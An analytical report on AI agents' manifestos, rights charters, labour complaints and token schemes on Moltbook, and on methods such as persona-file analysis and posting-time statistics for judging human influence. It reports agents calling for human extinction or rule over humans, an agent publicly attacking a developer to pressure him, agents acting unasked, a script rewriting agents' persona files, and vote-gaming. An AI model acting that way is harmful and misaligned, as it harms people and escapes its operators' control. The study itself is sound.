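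"THE AI MANIFESTO: TOTAL PURGE", which evil had posted 78 minutes earlier, starts from that position. In it, evil claims that humans used agents "as slaves" and that agents "no longer obey". The post gives no example of the slavery or of a command that an agent has disobeyed. Its stated mission is "total human extinction".

A call for human extinction differs from a call for autonomy because extinction would end the relationship between agents and humans rather than change it. Humans could grant autonomy in part, refuse it or bargain over it, but extinction leaves nothing to bargain over. A call for extinction also needs an extra premise, either that humans deserve to die or that agents can never be free while humans exist. "Total Purge" asserts the first, calling humans "a biological error", and does not argue the second.

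Xu and colleagues label "agent liberation and sovereignty" separately from extinction, enslavement or purge rhetoric. Their example of the first is a post whose author calls safety training a muzzle and objects that developers discard agents when a better version arrives. Their example of the second is a post titled "Rise Up Machines", which calls for agents to "stop serving and start reigning". Its author wants humans alive but subject to machines, so the second label covers domination as well as killing.

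The two kinds of text share much of their language, including tools, chains and awakening, so vocabulary is a poor way to tell them apart. A more reliable test is what would happen to humans if agents got what the author wants. In the Awakening posts, humans would lose control of agents and otherwise carry on, in two cases as partners. The test is useful even for texts that seem to take the humans' side, such as "NUCLEAR WAR", another post in the snapshot. Its author warns agents against human extinction because nobody would be left to maintain the power grid or make new chips, then proposes that agents wait until they can take over household robots and rule.

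## Reading charters, complaints about work and declarations of self-ownership

Unlike the Awakening posts, other texts from the same weeks give humans something definite to agree to. Agents on Moltbook drafted constitutions, threatened to sue over unpaid overtime and announced plans to cover their own running costs. The six questions used for the Awakening posts also apply to these texts, but when a demand is definite, a reader can also ask who could grant it and who would gain.

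### Charters for agents

In Moltbook's first days, an agent running on Claude created a submolt named the Claw Republic. Astral Codex Ten quoted its claim to be the "first government & society of molts" (agents) and reproduced about a third of its manifesto. In *72 hours of AI civilization*, the blogger topherhunt lists a constitutional republic with a draft bill of rights among the things agents produced. This is presumably the same project.

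Like the Awakening texts, the founder's appeal addressed other agents, but it also gave them something to join. Every right in a charter is a claim on somebody, so it helps to ask who would have to act differently under each clause. Members can honour a right against other agents, such as a right not to be spammed, through their own behaviour, but a right against operators, such as protection from deletion, depends on people who never signed the charter.

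topherhunt argues that a constitution and alignment training rest on different pictures of an AI. People write constitutions for citizens, who can harm the group and need rules to restrain them. They apply alignment training, which shapes a model's behaviour, to tools. On this view, agents that draft constitutions see themselves as citizens while developers treat them as tools, and the mismatch is dangerous whoever is right. The inference is weak, because a language model can write a constitution for bees if someone asks. topherhunt also concedes in a footnote that Reddit text in the training data probably influenced the agents' preference. In any case the two approaches can coexist, as a staff council and an auditor do in the same company. They conflict over particular clauses, for example one that bars operators from editing an agent's memory.

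*Building a trust layer for autonomous agents* is a more modest project. Its organisers point out that digital signatures can prove which agent is which but don't settle how anyone must treat an agent once it is identified. They want continuity of memory, transparent audits and a way to shut down responsibly when something goes wrong. People who worry about agents also want audits and shutdown. The organisers planned to collect stories on Moltbook, draft a bill of rights open to amendment, and then gather signatures.

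The draft charter came with a sensible rule that it should exclude rights nobody could enforce in 2026. One clause seems to break this rule by allowing agents to make contracts and hold assets independently. Courts generally treat software as property, so an agent could not enforce a contract in its own name.

*What the Tenant Needs*, an essay on the governance of agents, argues more fully for staying put. It holds that tenants' rights are about what a person needs to live somewhere and have little to do with leaving. Applied to a model, habitability would mean that whoever deploys it must not damage its capacity to work as designed. Quiet enjoyment, which in housing law protects a tenant from interference, would mean that nobody systematically gives the model tasks that undermine its function, such as feigning certainty that its training did not give it. This would also benefit users, since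 false certainty harms them. The argument is weak in its reliance on "as designed", because such a right protects whatever the developer built, and an Awakening author would call that design the cage.

### "Serve Without Subservience"

Crustafarianism is a religion that grew out of the lobster jokes on Moltbook. Fortune (2026) mentioned it alongside posts about "overthrowing" humans as content that had alarmed people, though its five tenets are much milder than those posts.

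Only the third, "Serve Without Subservience", deals directly with agents' standing. An early version continued, "Partnership, not slavery. Assistance, not obedience." molteper's version, in *Church of Molt*, a skill that agents could install, has "partnership, not ownership". The agent keeps serving in both versions, but the wordings support different demands. An agent that assists without obeying may turn down a task, which is a kind of freedom from assigned work. "Not ownership" doesn't address obedience and points towards self-ownership.

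The church's early joining script also rewrote an agent's persona file, SOUL.md, to include the tenets and the line "You are an awakened agent." If the agent later wrote a manifesto about partnership, it might be repeating the script without any new request from its operator. Another early tenet, "The Soul is Mutable", was that agents should edit themselves with intention, which fitted badly with a script that wrote the same text into every convert's file.

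Later versions were more cautious. molteper's script created SOUL.md or added to it. The script in ClawHub's *Crustafarianism*, which dates from about March 2026, reads SOUL.md only to find the agent's name and never writes to it. That version describes the tenets as values to reflect on. Although the church preaches against subservience, an agent may join only if its operator has explicitly asked it to. These changes address the security problem of a web page that gets agents to rewrite their own instructions.

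A developer has also turned the tenets into software. ClawKit describes a package called molt-life-kernel in which "Serve Without Subservience" is a function for getting human approval. The same three words can therefore be read as either a right to refuse a human's instructions or a duty to wait for them. The church's list of virtues is easier to apply. In ClawHub's version, courage means speaking truth to the operator when needed, and an operator gives up almost nothing by allowing that.

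### 1F916 and its human landlord

The forum 1F916, named after the Unicode code for the robot-face emoji, has a constitution of seven articles. Only agents may be citizens, while humans are "landlords, operators, and the people our citizens go home to". Each citizen is limited to one post, 20 comments and 50 votes a day. The forum rejects near-duplicates but does not filter by viewpoint, so an agent could post a manifesto there but could not publish thousands of copies from one account.

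According to the README in the forum's public code, an agent running on Claude maintains the site and writes the changes to its code. The front page text is stored with that code, so the agent probably wrote it, but the README lists no author. A human landlord holds the domain, the hosting account, the credentials and a veto.

The front page's best-known claim, in the passage that Rheingold quoted, is that the forum has "no human in the identity loop". This refers to registration, in which the forum issues each agent a secret key once and asks for no email address or X account. It does not rule out a human telling the agent what to post. Under the constitution, whoever holds the key is the citizen, so an operator who can read the key on the agent's disk can be the citizen too. An agent on this forum has more control of its identity than one on Moltbook, but outsiders have less information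 about who is responsible for it.

The maintainer has tried to deal with part of this problem. The 1F916 Protocol Project's *The Agent Record* (2026) is a proposal submitted in August to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes internet standards. Anyone may submit such a draft, and this one has no official standing. It describes a system already running for more than 600 agents:

1. The agent's actions go into a log in which each entry includes a fingerprint of the entry before it, so that nobody can quietly rewrite the past.
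2. Independent witnesses sign the state of the log every few minutes.
3. The agent records a fingerprint of its memory file. At its next session it computes the fingerprint again, and a mismatch shows that someone has changed the file.
4. Each key carries a disclosure of who holds it, such as the agent itself, a platform or a household.

According to the draft, the architecture "does not prevent operator control; it removes operator deniability." An operator can still edit the memory and tell the agent to carry on, but anyone with the file and the log can find out that the memory changed.

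### Complaints about work

Complaints about work are often funny, and it can be hard to tell which are meant seriously. Astral Codex Ten noted that some posts in m/agentlegaladvice, a submolt for legal questions, at least appeared hostile to the operator. The Express Tribune's *Moltbook Mirror* reports that an agent threatened to sue its human for emotional distress and unpaid overtime. The agent claimed that it had to debug code around the clock without a "molt day" off, that its owner had called its code "verbose", and that it had hired an AI lawyer. The same article describes an agent advertising its human for sale as "used" and "emotionally unavailable".

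The agent in the lawsuit demands pay and rest. Scott Alexander's test, whether a grievance is true, applies to each of its complaints separately. The remark about verbose code, if it was made, would be in the operator's chat log. The long hours are possible, though an OpenClaw agent on default settings is idle for much of the day. The claim for overtime fails because overtime requires agreed hours and a wage, and nothing in the report suggests that this agent had either.

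A day off is harder to interpret, because work does not change a model's weights. But when a long conversation exceeds the amount of text a model can take in at once, the agent compresses the earlier part and loses detail. In a popular Chinese post described by Astral Codex Ten, an agent called this constant forgetting "embarrassing", admitted it had registered a second Moltbook account because it had forgotten the first, and asked other agents for solutions. If rest is useful to an agent at all, it may be as a pause to save notes before compression.

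The Wichitan, a student newspaper in Texas, reported a more reflective complaint. An agent identified as Claude Opus 4.5 posted about the "existential weight of mandatory usefulness" and wrote that it occasionally wished to exist without having to produce value. It did not ask for pay or refuse any task. A language model runs only when it is processing or producing text, so an agent that produced nothing would be switched off for that time. The agent may have wanted time to write text that nobody needed, like this post. An operator could grant that by leaving it running with no assigned work, and a visit to Moltbook already comes close, since Schlicht built the site for agents' spare time.

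Talk of unionising had the same half-joking tone. One list of union demands included eight-hour rest periods, stable connections to Moltbook, 24 hours' notice before a human wipes an agent's conversation history, and no punishment for admitting ignorance instead of inventing an answer. An item labelled hazard pay for reading Twitter asked only for recognition. Several of these requests are reasonable, and users would benefit from the one about admitting ignorance. But agents would have less leverage than a human union, because the operator of a striking agent could start another from the same files within minutes.

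Complaints of this kind can still target real people. topherhunt cites an agent that published an attack on Scott Shambaugh to shame him into accepting its code. Some people thought the agent was merely playing a character, and Shambaugh replied that this was true but irrelevant, as it would be if a burglar were playing one. The agent's text was not a manifesto, since it complained about one piece of work, but the case shows why calling a text role-play does not settle how much it matters.

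Some agents wanted to do more work and to choose it themselves. In "The Nightly Build", a post in the Docs.rs snapshot, the agent Ronin described fixing one annoyance for its human at three every morning and advised others: "Don't ask for permission to be helpful." Another agent, walter-vambrace, agreed only for changes that the human could reverse, and ruled out sending emails or deleting anything important. Freedom to choose tasks in this way is the easiest kind for an operator to try out, because the limits are clear and a bad result can be undone. Experiments would be needed to find out whether tedious work makes agents more likely to write complaints.

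### From owning yourself to buying a token

Some agents demanded self-ownership without trying to sell anything. topherhunt describes a community on Moltbook that applied Marxist economics to relations between AIs and humans. Its central principle was that each agent has an inalienable right to control its own memory files. This demand is specific, and an operator could meet it by promising not to edit the files. But making the right inalienable goes too far, because agents sometimes save passwords or malicious instructions from web pages, and someone has to be able to remove them. 1F916's fingerprints and the notice the union demanded would protect an agent from secret changes while still allowing necessary ones.

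Other authors connected ownership to cryptocurrency. A cryptocurrency wallet is a pair of keys. The public key serves as an address for receiving money, and anyone with the private key can spend that money. Anyone can create a token within minutes on the website pump.fun.

On 31 January 2026, the account CryptoMolt announced the token $SHIPYARD in a post titled "No VCs. No presale. No permission." ("VCs" are venture capitalists.) Nineteen minutes later, the account Shipyard posted "We Did Not Come Here to Obey" with the same contract address, the string of characters that identifies the token to buyers. The two posts have much the same structure.

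1. They begin with a grievance. Humans "told us agents cant own anything", CryptoMolt wrote, and took back access to their services whenever they liked.
2. The grievance becomes a claim of independence, with an economy that no human controls.
3. The token then stands for that independence. CryptoMolt ended with "We ship. We earn. We own."
4. The reader gets an address at which to buy it.

The third step is the weak one, because holding $SHIPYARD tokens gives no control over an agent's memory, identity or running costs. The posts also describe the token's purpose differently. CryptoMolt presented it as a wage that agents would earn by contributing work or receiving upvotes, while Shipyard described it as giving holders access to a feed of market and political intelligence. A wage based on upvotes would also have been easy to game. Two days later, another agent published a script that it said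 added 30 to 40 votes from a single account.

Posts promoted tokens with appeals to loyalty as well as freedom. On the same day, KingMolt, who was seeking subjects, promoted a token with the line "Every buy is a pledge of loyalty." Both kinds of promotion encouraged agents to buy, and existing token holders were the most likely to gain. This commercial motive is also relevant to who prompted the posts.

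An agent named TommyToolbot had described the pattern about 100 minutes before CryptoMolt's post. It listed the grandiose manifesto, token launch, dedicated submolt and "command center" of an unnamed "megalomaniacal agent", evidently Shellraiser. It suggested asking whether a post is meant to make the reader think or do something. That test is too broad, since it also catches a charter open for signatures. A narrower question is whether the action sends money to someone, and to whom.

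### Who holds the wallet's keys

On 3 February the account IAMNOTHUMAN01 asked why humans were putting thousands of dollars into useless tokens while agents weren't "funding ourselves". The post wasn't selling anything. Its author correctly pointed out that agents need no permission to create a wallet, because free software can generate the keys. The author said agents could then fund themselves "if someone sends us SOL", the currency of the Solana network. That condition undermines most of the argument, since an agent that lives on gifts is not supporting itself. The author ended by asking whether agents were ready for financial autonomy.

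Creating the keys is easier than securing them, because the private key has to be stored somewhere, usually in a file on the operator's computer or with an outside service. An operator who can read the file can spend the money, and one who deletes the only copy makes the money inaccessible. The 1F916 Protocol Project lists several ways to hold a key, including one in which several parties each hold a key and a set number of them must agree. If any two of three keys are enough, an agent and an independent trustee could spend money without the operator. This works only if the operator cannot read the agent's key, which is hard to guarantee on the operator's own machine.

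The most practical plan came from AgentHenry, who claimed to run on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. It launched a token named $CLAWD because it was "tired of my human paying my API bills", meaning the charges for using a model. (Steinberger, whose program was once called Clawdbot, had publicly ruled out ever issuing a coin.) AgentHenry promised that 80% of trading fees would go to the agent's treasury. If the monthly bill is C and the fee is a fraction f of each trade, the volume of trading V needed to cover the bill is:

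V = C / (0.8 × f)

AgentHenry didn't state its bill or its fee. If the bill were $30 a month and the fee 0.3%, traders would have to exchange $12,500 worth of tokens every month to cover it. The agent would depend on speculators instead of its human, and speculators tend to lose interest.

Still, this is the only demand for self-ownership with a clear measure of success, which is whether the fees cover the bill. AgentHenry called the treasury "MY wallet" but did not mention who could read its private key. If the plan worked, the human would benefit first, through lower bills, and could still unplug the computer.

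1F916 is trying a similar experiment, summed up in its constitution as "can the robots pay their own rent?" The forum publishes its earnings and running costs, so outsiders can follow the result without buying anything.

### Comparing the demands

| Text | Demand | Who could grant it | Who would gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claw Republic | A government of agents | Agents, except where operators control the files | Its citizens |
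| Trust-layer charter | Lasting memory, audits, orderly shutdown | Operators and platforms | Agents and people who rely on them |
| Third Crustafarian tenet | Partnership | Operators | Depends on the terms |
| Overtime lawsuit | Pay and a day off | The operator | The agent, if it could keep the money |
| "Mandatory usefulness" post | Time without tasks | The operator | The agent, if idle time can benefit it |
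| Union list | Rest, notice, stable connections | Operators and Moltbook | Agents and users |
| Memory sovereignty | Control of memory files | Operators | Agents, but also anyone who had planted text there |
| $SHIPYARD posts | Ownership without permission | Nobody in particular | Existing token holders |
| AgentHenry's post | Payment of its own bills | Token traders | Its human first |

The demands that operators could grant right away are mostly small. An operator can give a day's notice before wiping a history, accept "I don't know" as an answer, or let an agent choose reversible tasks overnight. None of these requires deciding whether agents are conscious, and several would improve the agent's work. The agents making these demands generally expect to go on working with humans, which readers will miss if they classify the demands as "AI rebellion" for mentioning rights or unions.

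The moderate authors' favourite word, "partnership", is also their vaguest. Human partners can leave, and they can go to court if the other side breaks the agreement. A tenant, the more modest comparison, can at least complain to a housing authority. An agent would have to rely on its operator to keep any of these agreements. At best, a public log would show when the operator had broken one.

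## Finding out how a human may have shaped a post

Harlan Stewart, who investigated the viral screenshots, told a reporter for an article carried by Fortune that Moltbook probably held human writing, AI writing and "some kind of middle thing", where a human guides the topic and an AI writes the text. Most of the hard cases belong in the middle, though people who ask who prompted a manifesto usually expect the answer to be either a human or nobody. One operator may have ordered a demand for freedom on the morning of the post, while another may only have described the agent as stubborn weeks earlier.

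### Six routes

A theme can get into a post by six routes, listed here from the most direct human involvement to the least:

1. A human writes the text and posts it through the agent's account.
2. A human tells the agent to post on this theme now.
3. A human sets a rebellious character in the persona file, and the agent does the rest.
4. The forum's skill file suggests the topic.
5. The agent picks up the theme from posts it has just read.
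6. The model produces the theme from its training alone.

Each route leaves different traces, and no one can see all of them.

| Route | The public | The forum | The operator | The model's maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human writes the text | The post, and sometimes a boast on X | The request that delivered it | Knows, unless someone stole the key | No matching output |
| Instruction to post | Stray wording from the request | The request that delivered it | The chat log | The instruction and the reply |
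| Persona file | Account name and a steady character | Same as the public | The file and its edits | The file, sent along with requests |
| Skill file | The file itself | Every version of it | The downloaded copy | The file, if the agent has just read it |
| Other posts | Earlier posts with the same unusual terms | Which posts the account fetched | The session log | The posts the agent had just read |
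| Training | Similar texts from unrelated agents | Same as the public | A log with no other source for the theme | Whether the model repeats it in tests |

The last column applies only if the maker also hosts the model and keeps records. If an operator runs a downloaded model at home, the maker has no records to check. More than one route can also shape the same post, since an agent with a rebellious persona may post only after reading someone else's call to arms.

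### Text and orders from the operator

Posting by hand leaves the least evidence, because Moltbook receives a title, a text and a key, and none of these shows what produced the words. *Humans are infiltrating the social network for AI bots* (Field, 2026) quotes O'Reilly, who found the database fault, as calling human scripting "close to impossible to measure".

Scott Alexander points out in Astral Codex Ten that too many comments appeared on the site too quickly for humans to have typed them all. But a human could still have written the manifestos, since one person could write a handful in an afternoon. Alexander also warns that a human may have initiated any particularly interesting post. Posting times can show that some accounts post faster than a human could type, but an agent posting at that speed may still be following a human's instructions.

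In *Moltbook: After The First Weekend*, Alexander describes searching X for operators discussing the prompts they had given their agents. He found three examples, plus an agent that had posted about its prompt instead of carrying it out. Most of the prompts were some version of "go viral" or "be crazy". A manifesto is a reasonable response to either, because alarming posts spread. Four prompts are too few to show how common such instructions are, and Alexander suspects that people who gave more specific orders were less likely to admit it.

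Some operators give less specific instructions. An agent called S1nth, quoted in *Autoreflection*, reported that its human told it to "go post and shit" while he scrolled through his own feed. If that is accurate, the human asked for a post but left the subject open. An instruction to "go viral" also leaves the subject open, but it favours some subjects over others.

A reader without the chat log has to look for text left over from the chat, such as the list of translation options at the end of one Awakening post. Repeated wording is another clue. Tech Brew considered the large number of identical messages more typical of coordinated spam or human nudging than of independent text generation. That inference is fair when whole paragraphs are repeated, but weak when the repeated text is a stock phrase such as "forge our own destiny", which a model may produce many times without human help.

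Operators' own accounts need checking too. The human behind Crustafarianism, who posts as rk, wrote that the agent founded the religion "while I slept". Alexander at first treated this as evidence that individual agents were starting submolts, if rk was telling the truth. Days later he openly doubted the account. He also disbelieved an operator named Waldemar, who claimed that an agent told to save the environment had started, on its own, to spam other agents with instructions to shut down. An operator may have a reason to lie either way, because stories about runaway agents and boasts about having fooled everyone both attract attention. A dated log is better evidence, although an operator can edit that too.

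### What Alexander's own agent did

Alexander also ran a small trial, asking his own copy of Claude to take part in Moltbook. It wrote comments much like all the others, so an agent can sound like a typical Moltbook user without a human dictating the words. The trial doesn't show where the themes came from, because the agent had been asked to join in and could see other agents' posts. It also doesn't show how often an agent would demand its freedom, because the agent wrote comments rather than posts.

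Alexander then asked the agent whether its posts were genuine or just imitation. It answered that they were a mixture. It wrote that a post about the gap between sessions had "resonated" because it was debugging XML files for his game mod and that instance of it would soon end. Alexander thought that asking didn't solve the problem, since nobody knows how to interpret the answer either.

Alexander could check part of the answer, however, because he knew what work he had given the agent. Specific details about that work in a manifesto show that the agent's own circumstances influenced the text, though other things may have too. A complaint about XML files, for example, is hard to explain by training alone. The Awakening posts contain no such details, which fits a human's order, a borrowed theme or a model's habits equally well.

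### Commercial motives

Some operators could make money from a dramatic post, most obviously through cryptocurrency. The Daily Dot reported that at least 19% of Moltbook bots appeared to be launching coins. The token named after Shellraiser, the agent that declared itself king, had a listed market value of $4.35 million when Alexander looked, although he assumed the figure was fake.

People can also make money from the attention a post gets without promoting a coin. Andrej Karpathy, quoted by Field, complained of prompted and fake posts meant to "convert attention into ad revenue sharing". On X, that revenue would go to the person who shares the screenshot. A manifesto with no link or wallet address may therefore still be commercial, so it is worth finding out who first made it famous.

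The case of eudaemon_0, one of the best-known agents on the site, is less clear. It campaigned for encrypted messages between agents, asked its readers whether they had "a private space to think", and preferred a messaging app that its operator had built. Alexander read this as excessive loyalty, possibly with some direct control by the operator. *Autoreflection* describes the agent's day job as engineering a security tool for its user, so its working files would have been full of the subject even if nobody had told it to post about it. An agent can promote its human's product because someone told it to, or because most of what it has read is about that product.

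Alexander had similar doubts about agents that promoted technical freedom from the limits of being an AI. One of them, Otto, was advertising an app connected with its human's project. The app's X account described the promotion as autonomous. Alexander thought this was, at best, an agent advertising the project it was used on. He saw no sign of a natural interest in freedom.

Agents also paid each other for publicity. One offered other agents a dollar in cryptocurrency to review its human's product and post about it, and at least one seems to have collected. In a case like that, the person with a motive for the post doesn't know the operator of the account that published it, so checking who owns the account, as Stewart did with the messaging apps, would not identify the buyer.

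The University of Melbourne's *What the Moltbook experiment is teaching us about AI* describes authentic bot behaviour in the site's first few minutes, then, within hours, profit-seeking driven largely by human prompts. The change probably took longer, since agents were still holding long discussions about memory and consciousness the next day. But the forum was certainly commercial by 31 January, before any of the Awakening posts appeared.

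### Persona files and delegated agency

*When Agents Talk*, by 10a Labs, uses "delegated agency" for the ordinary arrangement on Moltbook, in which a human writes instructions and an automated system carries them out while dealing with other agents and whatever else it encounters on the site. The main instruction files include SOUL.md, HEARTBEAT.md, and MEMORY.md, which holds what the agent carries over between sessions.

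10a Labs acknowledges that the files constrain some agents more tightly than others. At one extreme are stock characters whose instructions are easy to guess, such as the pirate Captain Clawd and the rabbi OpenRabbi. AI-Noon's operator used it to remind the family of Islamic prayer times, and it began commenting on current issues in the manner of a Muslim jurist. The operator's setup influenced its posts on subjects that the operator may never have mentioned.

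There is statistical evidence that owners influence what their agents post. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) matched 10,659 agents with their owners' X accounts and compared them on 43 features of topic, values, emotion and style. Agents resembled their own owners more than they resembled randomly chosen users. The comparison cannot show how the resemblance arose. Configuring an agent or instructing it in chat would produce it, and an owner typing the posts by hand would probably produce the closest match.

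*MoltNet*, by contrast, reports that agents' posts matched their declared personas only weakly, and that the match weakened further as agents interacted. After a post won many upvotes, an agent posted more and drifted further from its stated character. The two findings are compatible, because agents can resemble their owners measurably but not closely, and because outsiders can compare posts only with what an agent declares in public, which may differ from its SOUL.md. If upvotes do cause this drift, an account's later manifestos may reflect its audience more than its operator.

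The name and description an agent registered with show the public one trace of its persona from the start. In the site's first days, for example, an account called DialecticalBot argued for AI Marxism. Given the name, someone or something had probably chosen the character before the first post.

### Suggestions from the skill file and the template

The skill file is the easiest of the six routes to check, because anyone can download it. It is unlikely to explain manifestos, since neither early nor later versions suggest making demands. OpenClaw's default files are a more likely source. Besides SOUL.md, they include IDENTITY.md, which describes filling it in as "the start of figuring out who you are". *Autoreflection* argues that the contemplative tone of early Moltbook comes more from such lines than from human philosophy online, which is mostly people arguing.

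That explanation is plausible for posts about identity. It explains less about the Awakening posts, because urging an agent to work out who it is is far from urging it to rise up. The default files also complicate the idea of human influence, because the person who wrote them has probably never heard of the agent, and the operator may only have left them unchanged.

### Themes picked up from other posts

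Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton business school, wrote that Moltbook was creating "a shared fictional context for a bunch of AIs", and he expected coordinated storylines to follow. Fortune (2026) quoted his post. If an agent reads ten posts about liberation before writing its own, those posts act much like a prompt, although no human gave it one.

*Autoreflection* traces one such theme. On 29 January AI-Noon introduced other agents to the isnad, the chain of narrators that Islamic scholars examine before they trust a saying attributed to Muhammad. Within hours, the agent eudaemon_0 took up AI-Noon's religious vocabulary and used the isnad as a model for checking who had written and audited a piece of software. Other agents then used the word "isnad" in 4,618 posts and comments. Of these, 69% named neither agent, 1,431 named eudaemon_0, and 34 named AI-Noon.

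A manifesto that mentions no source may therefore still have borrowed its theme. In this case, a man who wanted prayer reminders contributed to thousands of posts about software security, and there is no sign that he asked for any of them. More generally, 10a Labs says that instructions written for one agent can spread through the forum and lead to results that no single person controls.

Isnad was a rare word on Moltbook before AI-Noon used it, so its spread is easy to trace. "Chains" and "awakening" are harder to trace to a particular source because they appear in thousands of stories in any model's training data. Even for isnad, some of the exchange may have been private. Alexander suspected that the two agents had also talked through eudaemon_0's messaging app, and that the app kept AI-Noon's messages permanently in front of eudaemon_0. The forum would have no record of those conversations.

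### Themes from training

Tech Brew thought that any version of Moltbook would probably include a manifesto about destroying all humans, because people have written so much fiction in which robots do this. The site's Reddit-like format also helps models produce such posts. Alexander notes that Reddit is a major source of training text, so models should be unusually good at writing like its users.

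Models have introduced themes that nobody requested. Anthropic assigned one AI, Cash, to keep another, Claudius, focused on running a vending machine. Staff sometimes found in the morning that the two had chatted all night about "eternal transcendence". However, each could build on the other's messages, and talking about transcendence is quite different from demanding self-ownership.

An older experiment comes closer to rebellion. In July 2024 the philosopher Holly Lewis, who wrote *Autoreflection*, created a character on Butterflies, a social app for bots, and designed it to apply existentialism to itself. It began by posting selfies in a beret, but within hours it had become a malevolent AI compelled to destroy cities with drones. When Lewis pointed out that it couldn't write the simplest Python program, the bot ignored this. Lewis had asked for introspection, and the robot uprising most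 likely came from stories the model was trained on.

Dates can separate some of what a model learned in training from what it read later. According to *Autoreflection*, developers had fixed the weights of all the major models before Moltbook opened, and no new version came out until 5 February. Anything accurate that an agent wrote about Moltbook before then must have come from its files, its instructions or the feed, whereas a complaint about being chained by humans could also have come from training.

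### Whether a persona file makes the human the author

One view is that whoever writes the persona file is the author of the agent's posts. In a passage quoted in Schneier's *On Moltbook* (2026), MIT Technology Review describes even the posts that bots wrote as "more puppetry than autonomy". Cobus Greyling, whose company Kore.ai builds agents for businesses, goes further in the same passage and claims that nothing happens on Moltbook "without explicit human direction". "Explicit" is wrong for many posts, because an operator who installs the skill file and leaves the agent running has allowed it to post but hasn't told it what to write about. 10a Labs, which otherwise leans towards treating the human as the author, also concedes that agents' behaviour "cannot be reduced to simple human activity".

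The length of a post is weak evidence that the model, rather than a human, is responsible for it. If three lines about a defiant character yield a sixteen-sentence manifesto with metaphors and a call to action, the model supplied most of the text, but the human chose the defiance. Similarly, someone who orders a poem for a retirement party may supply ten words and receive forty lines, but the poem is about retirement because the customer wanted it to be.

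It helps to ask what would have been different without the human's contribution. A manifesto involves at least four decisions: whether to post at all, whether to write about agents' standing, which side to take, and what words to use. An operator might make the first three and leave the wording to the model, or might decide only that the agent should post. The demand came from the operator if the same model with a different persona would have praised obedience just as fluently, but not if it would have demanded freedom under almost any persona.

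Both readings can be right about the same post if a human chose the cause and the model followed the usual pattern for such texts. In judging whether a manifesto expresses anything about agents, the source of the demand matters more than the source of the prose. An operator who leaves an agent posting unsupervised can still be responsible for a text that nobody planned.

### One manifesto under three persona files

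Suppose an agent posts the text of "Awakening Code: Breaking Free from Human Chains" and its operator then publishes the agent's SOUL.md. The three files below are invented, except for the lines in the last one that come from OpenClaw's template.

**File A:** "You are a revolutionary. You believe AI agents must break free from human control. Spread this message."

The operator chose the theme and which side to take, and asked for the post to be made public. The model added the image of the puppeteer's strings and the call to rise up. The post shows that this model will write such a text when told to. It is not evidence that the agent would have wanted freedom under any other file.

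**File B:** "You are proud and restless. You distrust authority and say what you think."

The operator's file mentions neither AI nor humans. It gave the agent a distrust of authority, and something else turned that into a demand on behalf of all agents. That could have been posts in the feed, science fiction in the model's training data, or a chat message. The session log would show whether the agent had just read similar posts. Without the log, a reader can conclude that the operator made a manifesto more likely, but not that the operator asked for one.

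**File C:** OpenClaw's template, unedited, with its lines about becoming someone and having opinions.

This file would be the most interesting to find, but it wouldn't show that the post was unprompted. The operator could have left the template alone and still told the agent to "write something about robots breaking free". If the complete log contains no such request, the theme must have come from the default files, the feed or training. Even then, one post would be weak evidence about agents in general. If only one default agent in 10,000 wrote a manifesto, the roughly 185,000 active agents on Moltbook would still produce about 18. Measuring the real rate takes controlled experiments.

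For any of these files, the reader needs the version that existed before the post, because the agent may have edited the file since, perhaps after an attacker tricked it into doing so. If an agent started with File C, read manifestos for a week and then wrote File A for itself, it would look to a reader who saw only File A as if the operator had told the agent to call for revolution.

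## Testing authorship by posting times

An operator's chat log would usually show who asked for a manifesto, but outsiders seldom get to read these logs. They can see when an account posted, and Ning Li of Tsinghua University used posting times to test authorship. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li concluded that Moltbook's viral stories, including anti-human manifestos, were "overwhelmingly human-driven". According to *Autoreflection*, news outlets took this to mean that people seeking attention had produced many of the manifestos.

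### How the test works

The test relies on the heartbeat, which at first brought agents to Moltbook at most once every four hours. Li reasoned that an agent left alone would post at fairly even intervals, while human prompts, which come at any hour, would make the intervals irregular.

Li measures this rhythm with the coefficient of variation (CoV):

CoV = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / mean gap

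Two accounts can post equally often but differ in regularity, which the coefficient of variation (CoV) measures. For example, two accounts might each publish six posts in 20 hours, leaving five gaps with a mean of 4 hours. If the first account's gaps are 4, 4, 5, 4 and 3 hours, the squared differences from the mean add up to 2. Dividing by the five gaps gives a variance of 0.4, so the standard deviation is 0.63 hours. Dividing that by the mean gives a CoV of about 0.16. If the second account's gaps are 0.2, 0.3, 10, 0.5 and 9 hours, the squared differences add up to 101.4, the standard deviation is 4.5 hours and the CoV is about 1.13, reflecting its less regular posting.

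Li's data covered 226,938 posts by 55,932 agents over the 14 days ending on 10 February. The calculation left out comments, because agents often write them in reaction to others. It also ignored gaps of less than a second between posts, treating them as duplicate submissions. An account needed at least five posts, which give four gaps, to be included. Only 9,838 accounts had that many, so the test gives no result for 82% of the agents.

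| CoV | Li's class | Accounts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | Very regular | 584 | 5.9% |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | Regular | 926 | 9.4% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Mixed | 2,941 | 29.9% |
| 1.0 to 2.0 | Irregular | 3,722 | 37.8% |
| Above 2.0 | Very irregular | 1,665 | 16.9% |

Li calls the 15.3% of accounts below 0.5 "autonomous", which is roughly the same as "unprompted" in this report, and the 54.8% above 1.0 "human-influenced". The remaining 29.9% are ambiguous. These percentages are of accounts with five or more posts. The human-influenced group is just under 10% of all agents in the data.

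Li set the boundaries by statistical convention, not by measuring agents whose prompts were known, and acknowledges having no such agents to check the results against.

### Tracing six themes to their first accounts

Li then looked for the origins of six themes that had attracted attention. For each theme, Li used a keyword search to find the earliest post or comment, then looked up the timing class of the account that posted it. Li also compared each theme's share of posts before the site's shutdown and after its restart.

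| Theme | First seen (UTC) | First account's timing | Change in share | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | 28 January, 19:25 | Irregular | 10.2% to 4.0% | Human-seeded |
| Cryptocurrency | 29 January, 00:42 | Irregular | Fell 2.48-fold | Human-seeded |
| Crustafarianism | 29 January, 20:40 | Irregular | 0.51% to 0.18% | Human-seeded |
| Hostility to humans | 30 January, 01:01 | Mixed (0.881) | 0.43% to 0.06% | Human-seeded |
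| "My human" | Not stated | Unknown | 17.2% to 4.4% | Suggested by the platform |
| Secret languages | Not stated | Unknown | 0.75% to 0.48% | Mixed |

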